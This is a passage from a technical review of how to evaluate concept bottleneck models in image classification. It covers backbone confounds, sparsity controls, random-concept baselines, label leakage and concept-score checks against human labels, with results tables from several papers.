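| Source of concept labels | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
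|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 91.30% | 92.72% | 94.10% | 96.56% |
| CLIP | 89.16% | 92.22% | 93.66% | 95.84% |
| SigLIP | 90.12% | 91.74% | 93.68% | 96.14% |
| FLAIR | 87.00% | 89.68% | 90.08% | 93.84% |
| SAIL | 85.56% | 89.28% | 88.40% | 93.56% |

Accuracy differs by an average of 6.9 points between the worst and best backbone when the vision-language model is fixed, and by 3.8 points between the worst and best vision-language model when the backbone is fixed. Most of the backbone's effect is already present in the linear probe, which uses no concepts and varies in accuracy by 5.3 points across backbones.

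Yet their headline comparison lets the backbone vary. It sets CBM-Suite, with the best pairing for each dataset, against figures copied from the LaBo and LF-CBM papers:

| Dataset | CBM-Suite | LaBo | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.73% | 81.00% | 74.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.50% | 86.82% | 65.13% |
| Places365 | 54.64% | none | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 81.56% | 83.97% | 71.95% |

On CIFAR-100, CBM-Suite beats LF-CBM by 27 points, but the two use different backbones. CBM-Suite reaches 92.50 percent on the Perception Encoder. LF-CBM's result comes from a backbone whose linear probe gets only 70.10 percent, so no bottleneck on it could get near CBM-Suite's accuracy. When the FCBM experiments moved LF-CBM from a ResNet-50 to CLIP's ViT-L/14, its CIFAR-100 accuracy rose 17 points, from 64.62 to 81.98 percent, at a similar NEC and with no change of method.

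Tapli and colleagues state that the CUB result of 86.73 percent comes from a ResNet-18, but the usual CUB-trained ResNet-18 reaches only about 76.7 percent without a bottleneck. Their appendix lists the Perception Encoder with CLIP as the best pairing for every dataset except ImageNet100. That pairing would explain the result much better. The table also omits sparsity, although LaBo's layer is dense and LF-CBM's is not.

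Tapli and colleagues' own ablation is a fairer comparison because it uses the same ResNet-50 and labels for both models. On ImageNet100, a plain linear CBM gets 87.96 percent and the full CBM-Suite method gets 85.56 percent. They accept the lower accuracy because the non-linear model depends more on having relevant concepts. The headline margins over LF-CBM therefore aren't evidence that the method is more accurate.

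A tester should hold these things fixed, or report them where that isn't possible:

- The backbone and the data it learned from. At NEC 5 on CUB, VLG-CBM gets 60.38 percent with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 75.79 percent with a smaller ResNet-18 already trained on the 200 species.
- The linear probe's accuracy on each backbone. If two papers used different backbones and rerunning the models is impossible, the gap to the probe is a better basis for comparison than raw accuracy.
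- The number of concepts. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues compare models with 208 concepts (LF-CBM), 278 (M-CBM), 535 (VLG-CBM) and up to 8,192 (DN-CBM). At equal NEC, a larger vocabulary gives the solver more to choose from. Each method builds its own list, so exact matching may be impossible.
- The model that labels the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, M-CBM's ImageNet accuracy at NCC 5 fell from 72.18 to 56.76 percent, below LF-CBM's 62.20. Its vocabulary also shrank, from 2,648 concepts to 1,768.
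- The solver, including $\alpha$, the grid of penalties, the stopping rule and any extra loss terms. Distillation from a linear probe raised Tapli and colleagues' linear CBM from 87.96 to 90.37 percent, and other methods could use it too.
- The data split. De Santis and colleagues count about 6,000 training photos in CUB, while the FCBM paper lists 4,900. Choices such as the penalty or a detector's confidence threshold need a validation set separate from the test photos.
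- The random seeds. Srivastava and colleagues used one fixed seed and gave no error bars. M-CBM's results average three seeds, but all three share the same GPT-4.1 labels, so the spread of about 0.1 points on CUB leaves out variation in labelling.

Even with perfect controls, a finite test set can't reliably distinguish models with very similar accuracy. CUB has about 5,800 test photos, so an accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues choose one augmentation setting over another because it gets 75.83 percent instead of 75.73, a difference of about six photos. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.2 points.

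### Objections to a forced NEC

LaBo and LM4CV have dense final layers by design, and setting them to NEC 5 replaces or severely weakens those layers. Srivastava and colleagues trained a new sparse layer on LaBo's concept scores, so each ImageNet class could use its own five concepts from the whole vocabulary. But they cut LM4CV to five concepts in total, shared by all 1,000 classes.

We can therefore learn very little about LM4CV's concepts from its 3.77 percent. An untrained random concept layer with a sparse final layer over thousands of rows did better in the same experiment. Srivastava and colleagues blame LM4CV's dense design, which connects every class to every concept. That criticism is fair, because someone who will read only five concepts can't use a model that needs hundreds. But a sparse final layer on LM4CV's full vocabulary would have separated the quality of its concepts from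 the design of its final layer.

The same reasoning applies to LaBo. Its ANEC-5 fairly measures how accurate its concepts are when each class may use only five, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the published model. A good report gives both accuracies, with the NEC of each. Matching NEC is sometimes unnecessary because the sparser model is already more accurate. Wang and Paschke report 91.59 percent on CIFAR-10 for their tree-shaped model at an NEC of 6.9, against 91.15 percent for the post-hoc CBM at 56.8. Reducing the post-hoc CBM's NEC to about seven would almost certainly lower its accuracy, so this comparison doesn't need a rerun.

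A second objection concerns pruning. Deleting weights from a trained layer is a poor substitute for training a sparse one, as Wong and colleagues showed with layers placed directly on a ResNet-50's outputs. They kept only the ten largest weights per class, then only the others:

| Final layer (ImageNet) | All weights | Ten largest only | All but the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
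| Trained sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The dense layer spreads its evidence over many overlapping features, so either part of it alone can correctly classify more than half the images. In the sparse layer, the ten largest weights hold almost all the evidence. In the FCBM experiments, the accuracy lost to pruning was also hard to predict. Keeping the 30 most effective concepts, instead of learning which to keep, reduced accuracy by 16 points on CIFAR-10 but did not reduce it on Places365.

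Step 5 removes few weights because the layer it prunes is already sparse. If the nearest layer on the path has an NEC of 5.3, pruning to 5 removes about 6 percent of its non-zero weights, and those are the smallest. A tester can confirm that this is harmless by reporting accuracy before and after pruning. If the two accuracies differ by more than the test set's standard error, a finer grid of penalties near the target will give a layer with an NEC closer to 5 before pruning.

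The penalty removes some weights and also shrinks the ones it keeps. At NCC 5, LF-CBM classifies a great grey shrike correctly but with only 8 percent confidence, perhaps partly because of this shrinkage. Uneven shrinkage can also change the predicted class. Retraining the remaining weights without the penalty, while holding the removed ones at zero, would show how much accuracy is lost to shrinkage and how much to the limit on concepts.

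Equal sparsity also doesn't guarantee equal leakage. At NEC 5, with the same backbones, the original VLG-CBM beats M-CBM by about three points on CUB and two on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues left VLG-CBM out of their comparison because of its class-restricted labels. A concept that has become a detector for one class needs only one weight in the final layer, so a strict limit on NEC barely lowers the model's accuracy.

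## Running random-concept baselines

VLG-CBM's lead at NEC 5 could come from good concepts or from scores that act as class detectors, and comparing models at the same sparsity doesn't show which. A random-concept baseline helps distinguish the two: the tester builds the same kind of model with meaningless concepts and measures its accuracy. If that model does just as well, the real model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are good.

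### Four ways to remove the meaning

The four baselines below remove the meaning at different points in the pipeline, so they catch different leaks.

| Baseline | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | The concept layer $W_c$ becomes a frozen matrix of random numbers | Backbone, final layer |
| Random words | Nonsense replaces every concept name before labelling | Backbone, labelling model, training of $W_c$, final layer |
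| Irrelevant vocabulary | Real words from an unrelated subject replace the names | The same as for random words |
| Shuffled names | Each name moves to another concept's score | The true vocabulary and, if the shuffle comes last, the whole trained model |

The random projection is the easiest baseline to run because it needs no labels. The tester draws a $k \times d$ matrix from a standard normal distribution, multiplies the backbone's outputs by it, standardises the scores and trains the final layer as usual. Schmalwasser and colleagues also scale each row to unit length, but standardising the scores makes this unnecessary. If accuracy is good, the backbone and the final layer can classify well without any concepts.

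The random-word baseline reruns the whole pipeline, so the words have to pass every step. De Santis and colleagues drew dictionary words of three to eight letters and put "bird" in front of each, giving phrases like "bird pizza". The prefix makes Grounding DINO or GPT-4.1 more likely to mark the phrase as present in some photos. Without any such labels there is nothing to train on, and VLG-CBM drops every concept for which the detector finds no box.

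Testing with an irrelevant vocabulary of ordinary words complements the random-word test, because a text encoder may respond oddly to a string like "hboxpfschan" but has seen ordinary words many times. Tapli and colleagues took the nouns, adjectives and verbs from Wikipedia's article on Roman law and removed near-duplicates. The resulting list includes "magistrate" and "mancipatio", but also "features", "individual" and "military", some of which could describe a photo. A tester should read through the list and delete such words before using it.

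The effect of shuffling concept names depends on when it is done. Shuffling them after training leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, so the shuffled model's score serves as a baseline for any test that uses the names, such as agreement with human labels. This baseline can be high. If each concept is present in 10 percent of photos and the model marks 10 percent of photos as having it, an unrelated name still agrees with the labels $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82$ percent of the time. Near-synonyms raise the baseline further, because swapping "yellow belly" with "yellow underparts" barely changes the meaning. It is therefore better to swap names between different groups of similar concepts.

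Shuffling before the labelling step instead tests whether accuracy depends on giving each class the right descriptions. In a pipeline that gives each class its own list, the tester can assign the Bobolink's phrases to the crow and the crow's to the goldfinch, then train as normal. The phrases still describe birds well, and the detector should respond to them at roughly its normal rate.

### Matching the baseline to the model

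A baseline with more concepts, a better backbone or a denser final layer than the model under test will look too strong, and the reverse will make the model look too good. Five things need to match:

- The number of concepts, counted after filtering. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM both discard concepts during training, and they may discard more nonsense than real phrases, so the tester should start with a surplus of random words and cut to the same $k$.
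- The backbone, including the layer that supplies $z$.
- The sparsity. Both models go through the same solver, penalties and target NEC or NCC, preferably at several levels.
- The selection step. If the method picks its concepts from a larger pool using class labels, the random pool should go through the same selection.
- The seeds. Random concepts vary from draw to draw, so one draw is not enough. Tapli and colleagues trained their models ten times from different starting weights, but on a single set of random strings. Wang and Paschke repeated their experiments with three random seeds.

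Published baselines rarely match on all five, as the results below show.

### Results with random projections

Srivastava and colleagues included a random projection in their comparison at NEC 5.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random rows | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
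| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 4,096 | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 512 | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on birds | 512 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

On ImageNet with the CLIP backbone, the random layer's accuracy of 18.04 percent is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing, but more than 30 points below that of both trained models. On CUB with the bird-trained backbone, the random layer's accuracy is 15 points higher than LF-CBM's.

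That result is weaker evidence against LF-CBM than it looks. The random layer has 512 rows and LF-CBM has a little over 200 concepts on CUB, so the solver had more than twice as many rows from which to pick five per class. The mismatch is larger on CIFAR-10, where the baseline has 1,024 rows and the published LF-CBM has 128 concepts, but LF-CBM still outperforms the baseline there. A fair rerun on CUB would cut the random layer to LF-CBM's size. This might well reverse the order, but the rerun is needed to find out.

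The gap also depends heavily on the NEC. On CUB with the bird-trained backbone, ANEC-avg is 73.44 percent for the random layer and 69.11 for LF-CBM. Without the NEC 5 term, the averages over NEC 10 to 30 are about 74.3 and 72.2 percent, so most of the gap at NEC 5 closes at higher NEC. On ImageNet with the ImageNet-trained backbone, LF-CBM's lead over random shrinks from 19 points at NEC 5 to about 3 at higher levels. Srivastava and colleagues report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the random layer gets close to the best possible accuracy once the NEC is large enough.

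Schmalwasser and colleagues froze random projections of increasing size, trained a final layer on each and plotted accuracy against the number of concepts. On CIFAR-100, accuracy climbs towards that of the backbone with no bottleneck. They added trained models to the same plot, using concepts from ConceptNet, GPT-3 and Broden, a collection of images that people labelled with textures, colours and objects. With the same number of concepts, the trained models were only marginally more accurate than the random ones. The curves for CIFAR-10, CUB and Elements have the same shape.

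LF-CBM beat random concepts by 27 points on CIFAR-100 in one experiment, but trained models had almost no lead in the other. The most likely reason is how the final layer was trained. Srivastava and colleagues limited it to five weights per class. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a sparsity penalty, but they trained with Adam, an ordinary gradient method that leaves few weights at exactly zero. Their comparison matches the number of concepts but not sparsity, and the earlier one does the reverse, so a tester needs to match both.

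### The backbone sets the strength of the baseline

The two CUB rows use the same photos, the same 512 random rows and the same NEC, and differ only in the backbone. Their accuracies are 25.37 and 68.91 percent.

The ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so photos of one species sit close together in its output space. Almost any direction through that space therefore gives similar scores to two Bobolinks and different scores to a Bobolink and a crow. Five such directions provide much of the information needed to identify the species. CLIP's outputs also vary with the background, pose and style of the photo, and scores along a random direction mostly reflect that variation.

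A useful measure of a baseline's strength is its accuracy as a share of what the same backbone reaches with no bottleneck. At NEC 5, this share is about 90 percent for CUB with the bird-trained backbone and 54 percent for ImageNet with the ImageNet-trained one. The Places365 backbone is also trained on ImageNet, so it was not trained to separate scenes, and the random layer gets 17.57 percent accuracy, or 36 percent of the accuracy with no bottleneck.

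Beating random projections on CLIP is therefore no evidence of how the same method would do on a bird-trained backbone. The comparison can also be unfair, because a faithful model can lose to the random layer on such a backbone, especially at a low NEC. A score that measured only belly colour would discard most of what the ResNet-18 had learned about species, whereas a random mixture of its outputs would keep some of all that information.

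### Results with random and irrelevant words

The random-word test goes back to Yan and colleagues, who found in 2023 that random vocabularies matched language-model concepts once there were enough of them. De Santis and colleagues put "enough" at roughly half the backbone's dimension when the final layer is dense. (A similar result for CLIP's zero-shot classification, where random descriptors in the prompt work about as well as sensible ones, concerns a different setting with no trained final layer.)

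Wang and Paschke ran the most systematic comparison, on five datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has a 512-dimensional output. They gave each model the same number of concepts. The datasets include UCF-101, which contains frames of human actions, and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | Linear probe | Share of the gap that LaBo closes |
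|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% | 27% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% | 35% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% | 17% |

The last column is LaBo's gain over random phrases, divided by the distance from random phrases to the linear probe. On general objects, LaBo's selected phrases beat random strings of dictionary words by only one to three points. On birds, the gain is nearly 13 points. CLIP's backbone is general-purpose, so phrases about plumage probably pick out parts of its output that random phrases mostly miss. All these models use nearly every concept for every class, with an NEC of about 57 out of 60 on CIFAR-10, so the results apply only to dense models.

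Wang and Paschke summarise the comparison with a metric they call Semantic Improvement over Random Concepts (SIR):

$$\mathrm{SIR} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{sem}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rand}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rand}}} \times 100\%$$

On CIFAR-10, SIR is 1.94 percent for LaBo and 19.78 percent for the paper's own tree-shaped model. The tree's accuracy with real concepts is 91.59 percent, less than a point above LaBo's. Nearly all of the difference in SIR comes from accuracy with random phrases, which SIR both subtracts and divides by, and which is only 76.46 percent for the tree. This is partly by design, since a tree with few concepts at each branching point leaves less room for random ones. But the tree also has an NEC of 6.9 against LaBo's 57.7, and a flat model cut to seven concepts per class would lose accuracy with random phrases too, so comparing the SIR of two models is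 fair only at equal sparsity.

The selection step matters as well. The tree's real concepts come from a regression that picks the phrases most useful for separating the classes, while the random phrases come straight from a pool. In a separate test, Wang and Paschke replaced that regression with a random choice from the same real phrases:

| Concepts in the tree | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
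| Random phrases | 76.46% | 72.76% | 47.08% |
| Real phrases, chosen at random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Real phrases, chosen by regression | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

The first row comes from the main experiment and the other two from the ablation, whose settings differ slightly, so the differences are approximate. On CIFAR-10, real phrases chosen at random are only about five points better than random phrases, and the regression adds another 11. On CUB, the real phrases add about ten points and the regression about eight. Some of what SIR measures as the effect of meaning comes from using the class labels to choose concepts.

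### Linear and non-linear concept layers

Random strings hurt Tapli and colleagues' non-linear model far more than the linear one on both Places365 and ImageNet100. In both cases, the target scores came from SAIL, a vision-language model, and the linear and non-linear versions used the same hyperparameters.

The concept counts in this experiment probably didn't match, since the relevant vocabulary for ImageNet100 has 4,751 concepts and the random one has 2,500 strings. The mismatch shouldn't affect the linear model, because 2,500 concepts are still enough for a full copy. It could account for some of the non-linear model's 25-point loss on ImageNet100, and a run with 2,500 of the relevant concepts would show how much.

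A random projection is a natural baseline for a linear concept layer. For a non-linear layer, the closest equivalent is a network of the same shape with random, frozen weights, but running random words through the full pipeline is a better test because it includes the effects of training.

### When the labels give away the class

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a small NEC controls leakage, citing a random projection whose accuracy drops sharply at NEC 5. De Santis and colleagues got a very different result when they ran VLG-CBM's own pipeline on CUB with random words, such as "bird pizza", in place of every concept name. The model reached about the same accuracy as the backbone with no bottleneck (76.67 percent) at an NCC of only 1.5, meaning each prediction needed one or two meaningless concepts.

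The cause is the labelling step. VLG-CBM prompts the detector with only the concepts on the list for the photo's own class. De Santis and colleagues kept those assignments and changed only the words. If "bird pizza" is on the Bobolink's list alone and the detector would find it in a random half of all photos, about 15 of CUB's roughly 30 Bobolink training photos get a positive label, and the other 6,000 or so training photos get none. The concept layer can fit these labels only by learning to recognise Bobolinks. If the detector instead checks every photo for "bird pizza", about 3,000 photos from all species get a positive label at random, and the layer can do no better than predict a probability of one half for every photo.

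The random projection can't reveal this leak because it skips the labelling step. High sparsity doesn't prevent the leak, since a class detector needs only one weight in the final layer.

A model that needs concepts to recognise birds should usually do better when it may use more of them, so a flat accuracy curve is a good reason to run the random-word test. VLG-CBM's published curve on CUB with a bird-trained backbone is nearly flat, with 75.79 percent accuracy at NEC 5 and an average of 75.82 percent over NEC 5 to 30. Srivastava and colleagues present such flat curves as a strength.

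De Santis and colleagues then removed the restriction, so the detector labelled every concept on every photo. Each photo needed several passes because Grounding DINO accepts at most 256 tokens of text at a time. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random words, then rose again as they allowed more concepts. The real words beat the random ones only slightly at low NCC. So the restricted labels had supplied much of VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB, and its real concept names added little.

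De Santis and colleagues tested M-CBM in the same way. Real concepts clearly beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from an NCC of about 10 upwards. They conclude that limiting NCC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because models with random words still do far better than chance. A detector that marks "bird pizza" in a photo is presumably responding to some visual feature, such as the bird's size or colour, and the concept layer can learn that feature.

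The M-CBM comparison changes both the concept names and the reference images. In the normal pipeline, GPT-4.1 receives a grid of 25 reference images along with each concept's name. De Santis and colleagues left the grids out of the random-word version so that the images wouldn't reveal the original concepts. Part of the lead at low NCC could therefore come from the images instead of the names. They have some evidence against this. When they replaced a fifth of the reference images with images of a different concept, GPT-4.1 wrongly marked that concept's photos as positive 23.2 percent of the time, against 19.8 percent for other negatives, and the difference was not statistically significant. The names seem to account for most of the lead, though a run with random names and the original grids would test this directly.

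Restricting labels to a concept's own classes saves a lot of computing and stops the detector from finding a blue head on a crow. However, the restriction leaks more class information when fewer classes share each concept. Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels on CUB also follow the species exactly, but many species share each attribute, so no single attribute reveals the species. Before training, a tester can count the classes that have at least one positive label for each concept. If most concepts have only one or two such classes, the concept layer will learn class detectors, whatever the concepts are called.

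M-CBM reduces the labelling work by labelling only a sample of images for each concept, spread across the classes. A VLG-CBM user could do something similar by labelling each concept on images from its own classes plus a random sample from the others.

### Reading the gap

A model's lead over its random baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how large that lead could be. On CUB with the bird-trained backbone at NEC 5, the random projection gets 68.91 percent and the backbone without a bottleneck gets 76.70, so a model that matched the backbone would lead by only about eight points. VLG-CBM's lead of seven points is close to that maximum. On ImageNet with the ImageNet-trained backbone, the gap between the random projection and the backbone is about 35 points, of which LF-CBM closes 54 percent and VLG-CBM 91 percent.

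A large lead over the random projection could come from real concepts or from a leak in the labels, and the random-word baseline can distinguish the two. On CUB, VLG-CBM has a large lead over random projections but almost none over random words, so its advantage came from the labelling procedure. A large lead over both baselines is much better evidence of real concepts, but it doesn't show that each name fits its score. For example, scores from a vocabulary of bird terms could separate birds well even if the "long tail" score tracks something else about long-tailed species.

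A small accuracy gap between real and random concepts shows only that the tester can't use accuracy to distinguish them at this sparsity and on this backbone. It doesn't prove that the real concepts are meaningless or that the model relies on leaked information, because the gap can be small even with perfect concept detectors if the final layer is dense. The tester then has to compare the concept scores with the images.

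The same caution applies when the random baseline scores higher. LF-CBM may have scored lower than the random layer on CUB because its concepts are poor, because it has fewer of them, or because they are faithful but less informative than a species classifier's own outputs.

The tester should also check whether small accuracy differences are just noise. One percentage point of accuracy on CUB is about 58 test photos. Since both models classify the same photos, the tester can count those that only one model gets right, and should repeat this for several random draws of concepts.

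### Checking the vocabulary before training

All these baselines require training at least a final layer. Tapli and colleagues propose a check that needs only the vocabulary, the images and a vision-language model. For each image, they compute the model's similarity to every concept name, standardise the scores and keep the 100 highest, $s_1,\dots,s_{100}$. A softmax turns these into proportions, and the score is their entropy:

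$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_l}},\qquad H=-\sum_{j} p_j\log p_j$$

The entropy is lowest when a few concepts stand out and highest, at $\log 100 = 4.605$, when all 100 score the same. The idea is that a suitable vocabulary has a few names that fit each image well, while an unsuitable one has many that fit about equally badly. A second version averages the scores over each class before taking the entropy, to reflect which concepts matter for the task.

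| Vocabulary | ImageNet100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | Places365, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

The check works well with SAIL. The value of $e^H$ is roughly the number of concepts that share the score. It is about 39 for the relevant vocabulary on ImageNet100 and 96 for random strings. The ordering stays the same when the cut-off is 10 or 250 concepts instead of 100.

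With CLIP, which most label-free models use, the Roman law vocabulary ties with the relevant one on ImageNet100 and scores better on CUB and Places365. With FLAIR, it scores better on two of the three datasets. These results, reported by Tapli and colleagues, contradict their claim of a clear separation across all datasets and models. Averaging by class puts the relevant vocabulary ahead in some of these cases, but not for CLIP on CUB. The class-averaged figures on CUB for CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP are identical to the per-image ones, which suggests a copying error.

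Vocabulary size is another problem, and keeping only the top 100 scores doesn't fully remove it. Tapli and colleagues report 370 concepts in the CUB vocabulary and 2,500 random strings. The top 100 scores out of 370 include many middling ones, which lowers the entropy, while the top 100 out of 2,500 are all fairly extreme and closer together. If the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the expected entropy would be about 4.42 for 370 and 4.51 for 2,500. This difference of 0.09 is as large as the one between the two vocabularies with CLIP on CUB, so size alone could explain CLIP's result.

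They also tried using the score to clean up a vocabulary. They mixed CUB's attributes with random words, which made up a quarter of the set, then repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9 percent of the removed concepts, against 13.7 percent when they removed concepts blindly. Blind removal should hit random words about 25 percent of the time, so both figures are strangely low, and the result is weak evidence that the score can find bad concepts.

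The entropy is still useful as a quick screen if the tester compares each vocabulary with the same number of random strings under the same vision-language model. A relevant vocabulary that scores no better than the strings is a poor candidate for that model. A low entropy doesn't guarantee anything about the finished CBM, because the score is computed without the backbone, the concept layer or the final layer.

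## Checking concept scores against what is in the image

Comparing concept scores with labels of which concepts are present in each photo directly tests whether a score named "long tail" goes up when the bird has a long tail. Random baselines can't show this because they compare class accuracies.

### Choosing a measure

Accuracy, the share of photos where a yes/no reading of the score matches the true label, is a poor measure because most concepts are rare. If 2 percent of photos show a forked tail, a score that always indicates "absent" is 98 percent accurate. Accuracy also requires a cut-off between present and absent, and a score trained to follow CLIP's similarities has no natural cut-off.

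Debole and colleagues therefore use ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random photo with the concept scores higher than a random photo without it. Suppose two photos with a forked tail score 2.1 and 0.4, and three without one score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The photo with the forked tail scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. A score that can't distinguish photos with the concept from photos without it has an ROC-AUC of 0.5, however rare the concept is. ROC-AUC also requires no cut-off.

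ROC-AUC can be high even when most "present" readings are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photos show the concept, and a cut-off flags 80 of them along with 10 percent of the other photos. The ROC-AUC could be about 0.93, yet only 80 of the 1,070 flagged photos, about 7 percent, would show the concept. Testers should therefore report precision, the share of "present" readings that are right, alongside ROC-AUC.

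An average over hundreds of concepts can hide dozens that don't work at all. De Santis and colleagues report ROC-AUC averaged over all concepts and over the worst tenth. The modified VLG-CBM is again the version without class-restricted labels.

| Dataset | Model | All concepts | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | VLG-CBM, changed | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| CUB | M-CBM | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| ISIC2018 | VLG-CBM, changed | 73.4% | 52.9% |
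| ISIC2018 | M-CBM | 80.6% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | M-CBM | 88.9% | 78.4% |

On CUB, about 53 of the modified VLG-CBM's 535 concepts do no better than guessing. But each model's test labels come from the same kind of labelling model as its training labels, Grounding DINO for VLG-CBM and GPT-4.1 for M-CBM. De Santis and colleagues point out that a high score therefore shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. If Grounding DINO marked "forked tail" on every bird in flight, a layer that had learned to detect flight would score very well on that concept.

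The worst tenth also contains some concepts that score low by chance, because a ROC-AUC based on five positive photos is very noisy. It helps to leave out concepts with fewer than about 20 positives, and to list the worst concepts only among those with a non-zero final-layer weight, since a concept with zero weight doesn't affect the model's predictions.

### Birds with labelled attributes

CUB has attribute labels, but a concept written by a language model, such as "long slender beak", may not exactly match any of them. Debole and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model the reference vocabulary, which tests the method but not the model people will use. Matching concepts to labels by hand does test that model, but only on the concepts that have a matching label.

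CUB's attribute labels contain many errors. A single crowd worker without expertise judged each attribute, and some distinctions, such as a red belly versus a rufous one, are subjective. If a tenth of an attribute's labels are wrong, a model that scores the attribute correctly in every image will match only 90 percent of them. CUB is therefore better for comparing models than for judging a single model.

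With the majority-vote labels, a concept score can also get a high ROC-AUC just by recognising species. If ten species are labelled "black wings", a detector for those ten species gets a ROC-AUC near 1 even if it ignores the wings. The usual CUB backbone was trained to tell these species apart, so a concept layer could easily learn such a detector.

The original photo-by-photo labels allow a stricter check. Male Bobolinks in breeding plumage have black undersides and females have buff ones. If the "black belly" score is higher for the males, it responds to something other than the species. A tester can compute ROC-AUC within each species that has at least five photos with the attribute and five without, then average the results. Annotator errors account for some of the variation within a species and pull these values towards 0.5, so carefully relabelling a few attributes by hand is worthwhile.

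### Three label-free models on three datasets

Debole and colleagues tested LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM against human labels on three datasets. Shapes3d has rendered objects in coloured rooms. It has 42 concepts, and the class is whether the object is a red pill. CelebA has photos of celebrities. It has 39 concepts, such as "wearing necktie", and the class is the person's gender. CUB has the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept.

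They added two models for reference: an ordinary CBM trained on the human labels, and a CBM trained on yes/no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. Each cell gives the F1 score for the class (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), then the concept AUC.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
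| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Most of the concept values are below 0.5, which is odd for a ROC-AUC. A ROC-AUC of 0.3 would mean that scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent, and so many models are unlikely to have reversed scores. The values look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, though this is a guess. On that metric, a score no better than chance gets a value equal to the share of images that show the concept. In Shapes3d, each image shows 5 of the 42 concepts, so that share averages about 12 percent. The CBM trained on human labels is a reference point under either metric.

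Class accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality as measured against that reference. On Shapes3d, LF-CBM predicts the class nearly as well as the human-labelled CBM, but its concept scores are far worse. On CelebA, all three label-free models predict the class slightly better than the human-labelled CBM, but their concept scores are about half as high. On CUB, VLG-CBM has by far the best concept scores of the three but a lower class score than LF-CBM. LaBo's class score on CUB is poor, probably because it was the only model whose backbone was not trained on birds.

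Two more measures check whether each score tracks one concept or a mixture. For both, Debole and colleagues train a random forest to predict every true concept from all of the model's scores and record how much the forest relies on each score. Disentanglement is 1 if each score helps predict only one concept and 0 if each helps equally with all of them. The oracle impurity score compares this pattern of reliance with the pattern among the true concepts, so it doesn't penalise a model for correlations in the data.

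Disentanglement and impurity mostly agree with the concept AUC. Across 75 trained models, the AUC has a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity (lower impurity is better). These are five seeds of each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 independent results. Still, someone who has already computed a per-concept AUC will probably learn little more from the other two measures.

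### Replacing the trained layer with a correct rule

An oracle classifier tests all the concept scores together. Suppose a model's "red" score responds to blue objects and its "blue" score to red ones. A trained final layer gives the "red" score a positive weight for the blue classes and makes no mistakes. The oracle's fixed rule, which treats a high "red" score as evidence of red, gets every red and blue object wrong.

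Schmalwasser and colleagues ran this test on Elements with a small convolutional network as the backbone. The network had been trained to identify objects in pictures containing several objects. The CBMs then had to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes.

The first four rows of the table are post-hoc CBMs that learned their concepts from correctly labelled images of different kinds. The other models learned from the task's own images, with imperfect labels. Concept accuracy is plain accuracy on the task's images.

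| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained layer | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
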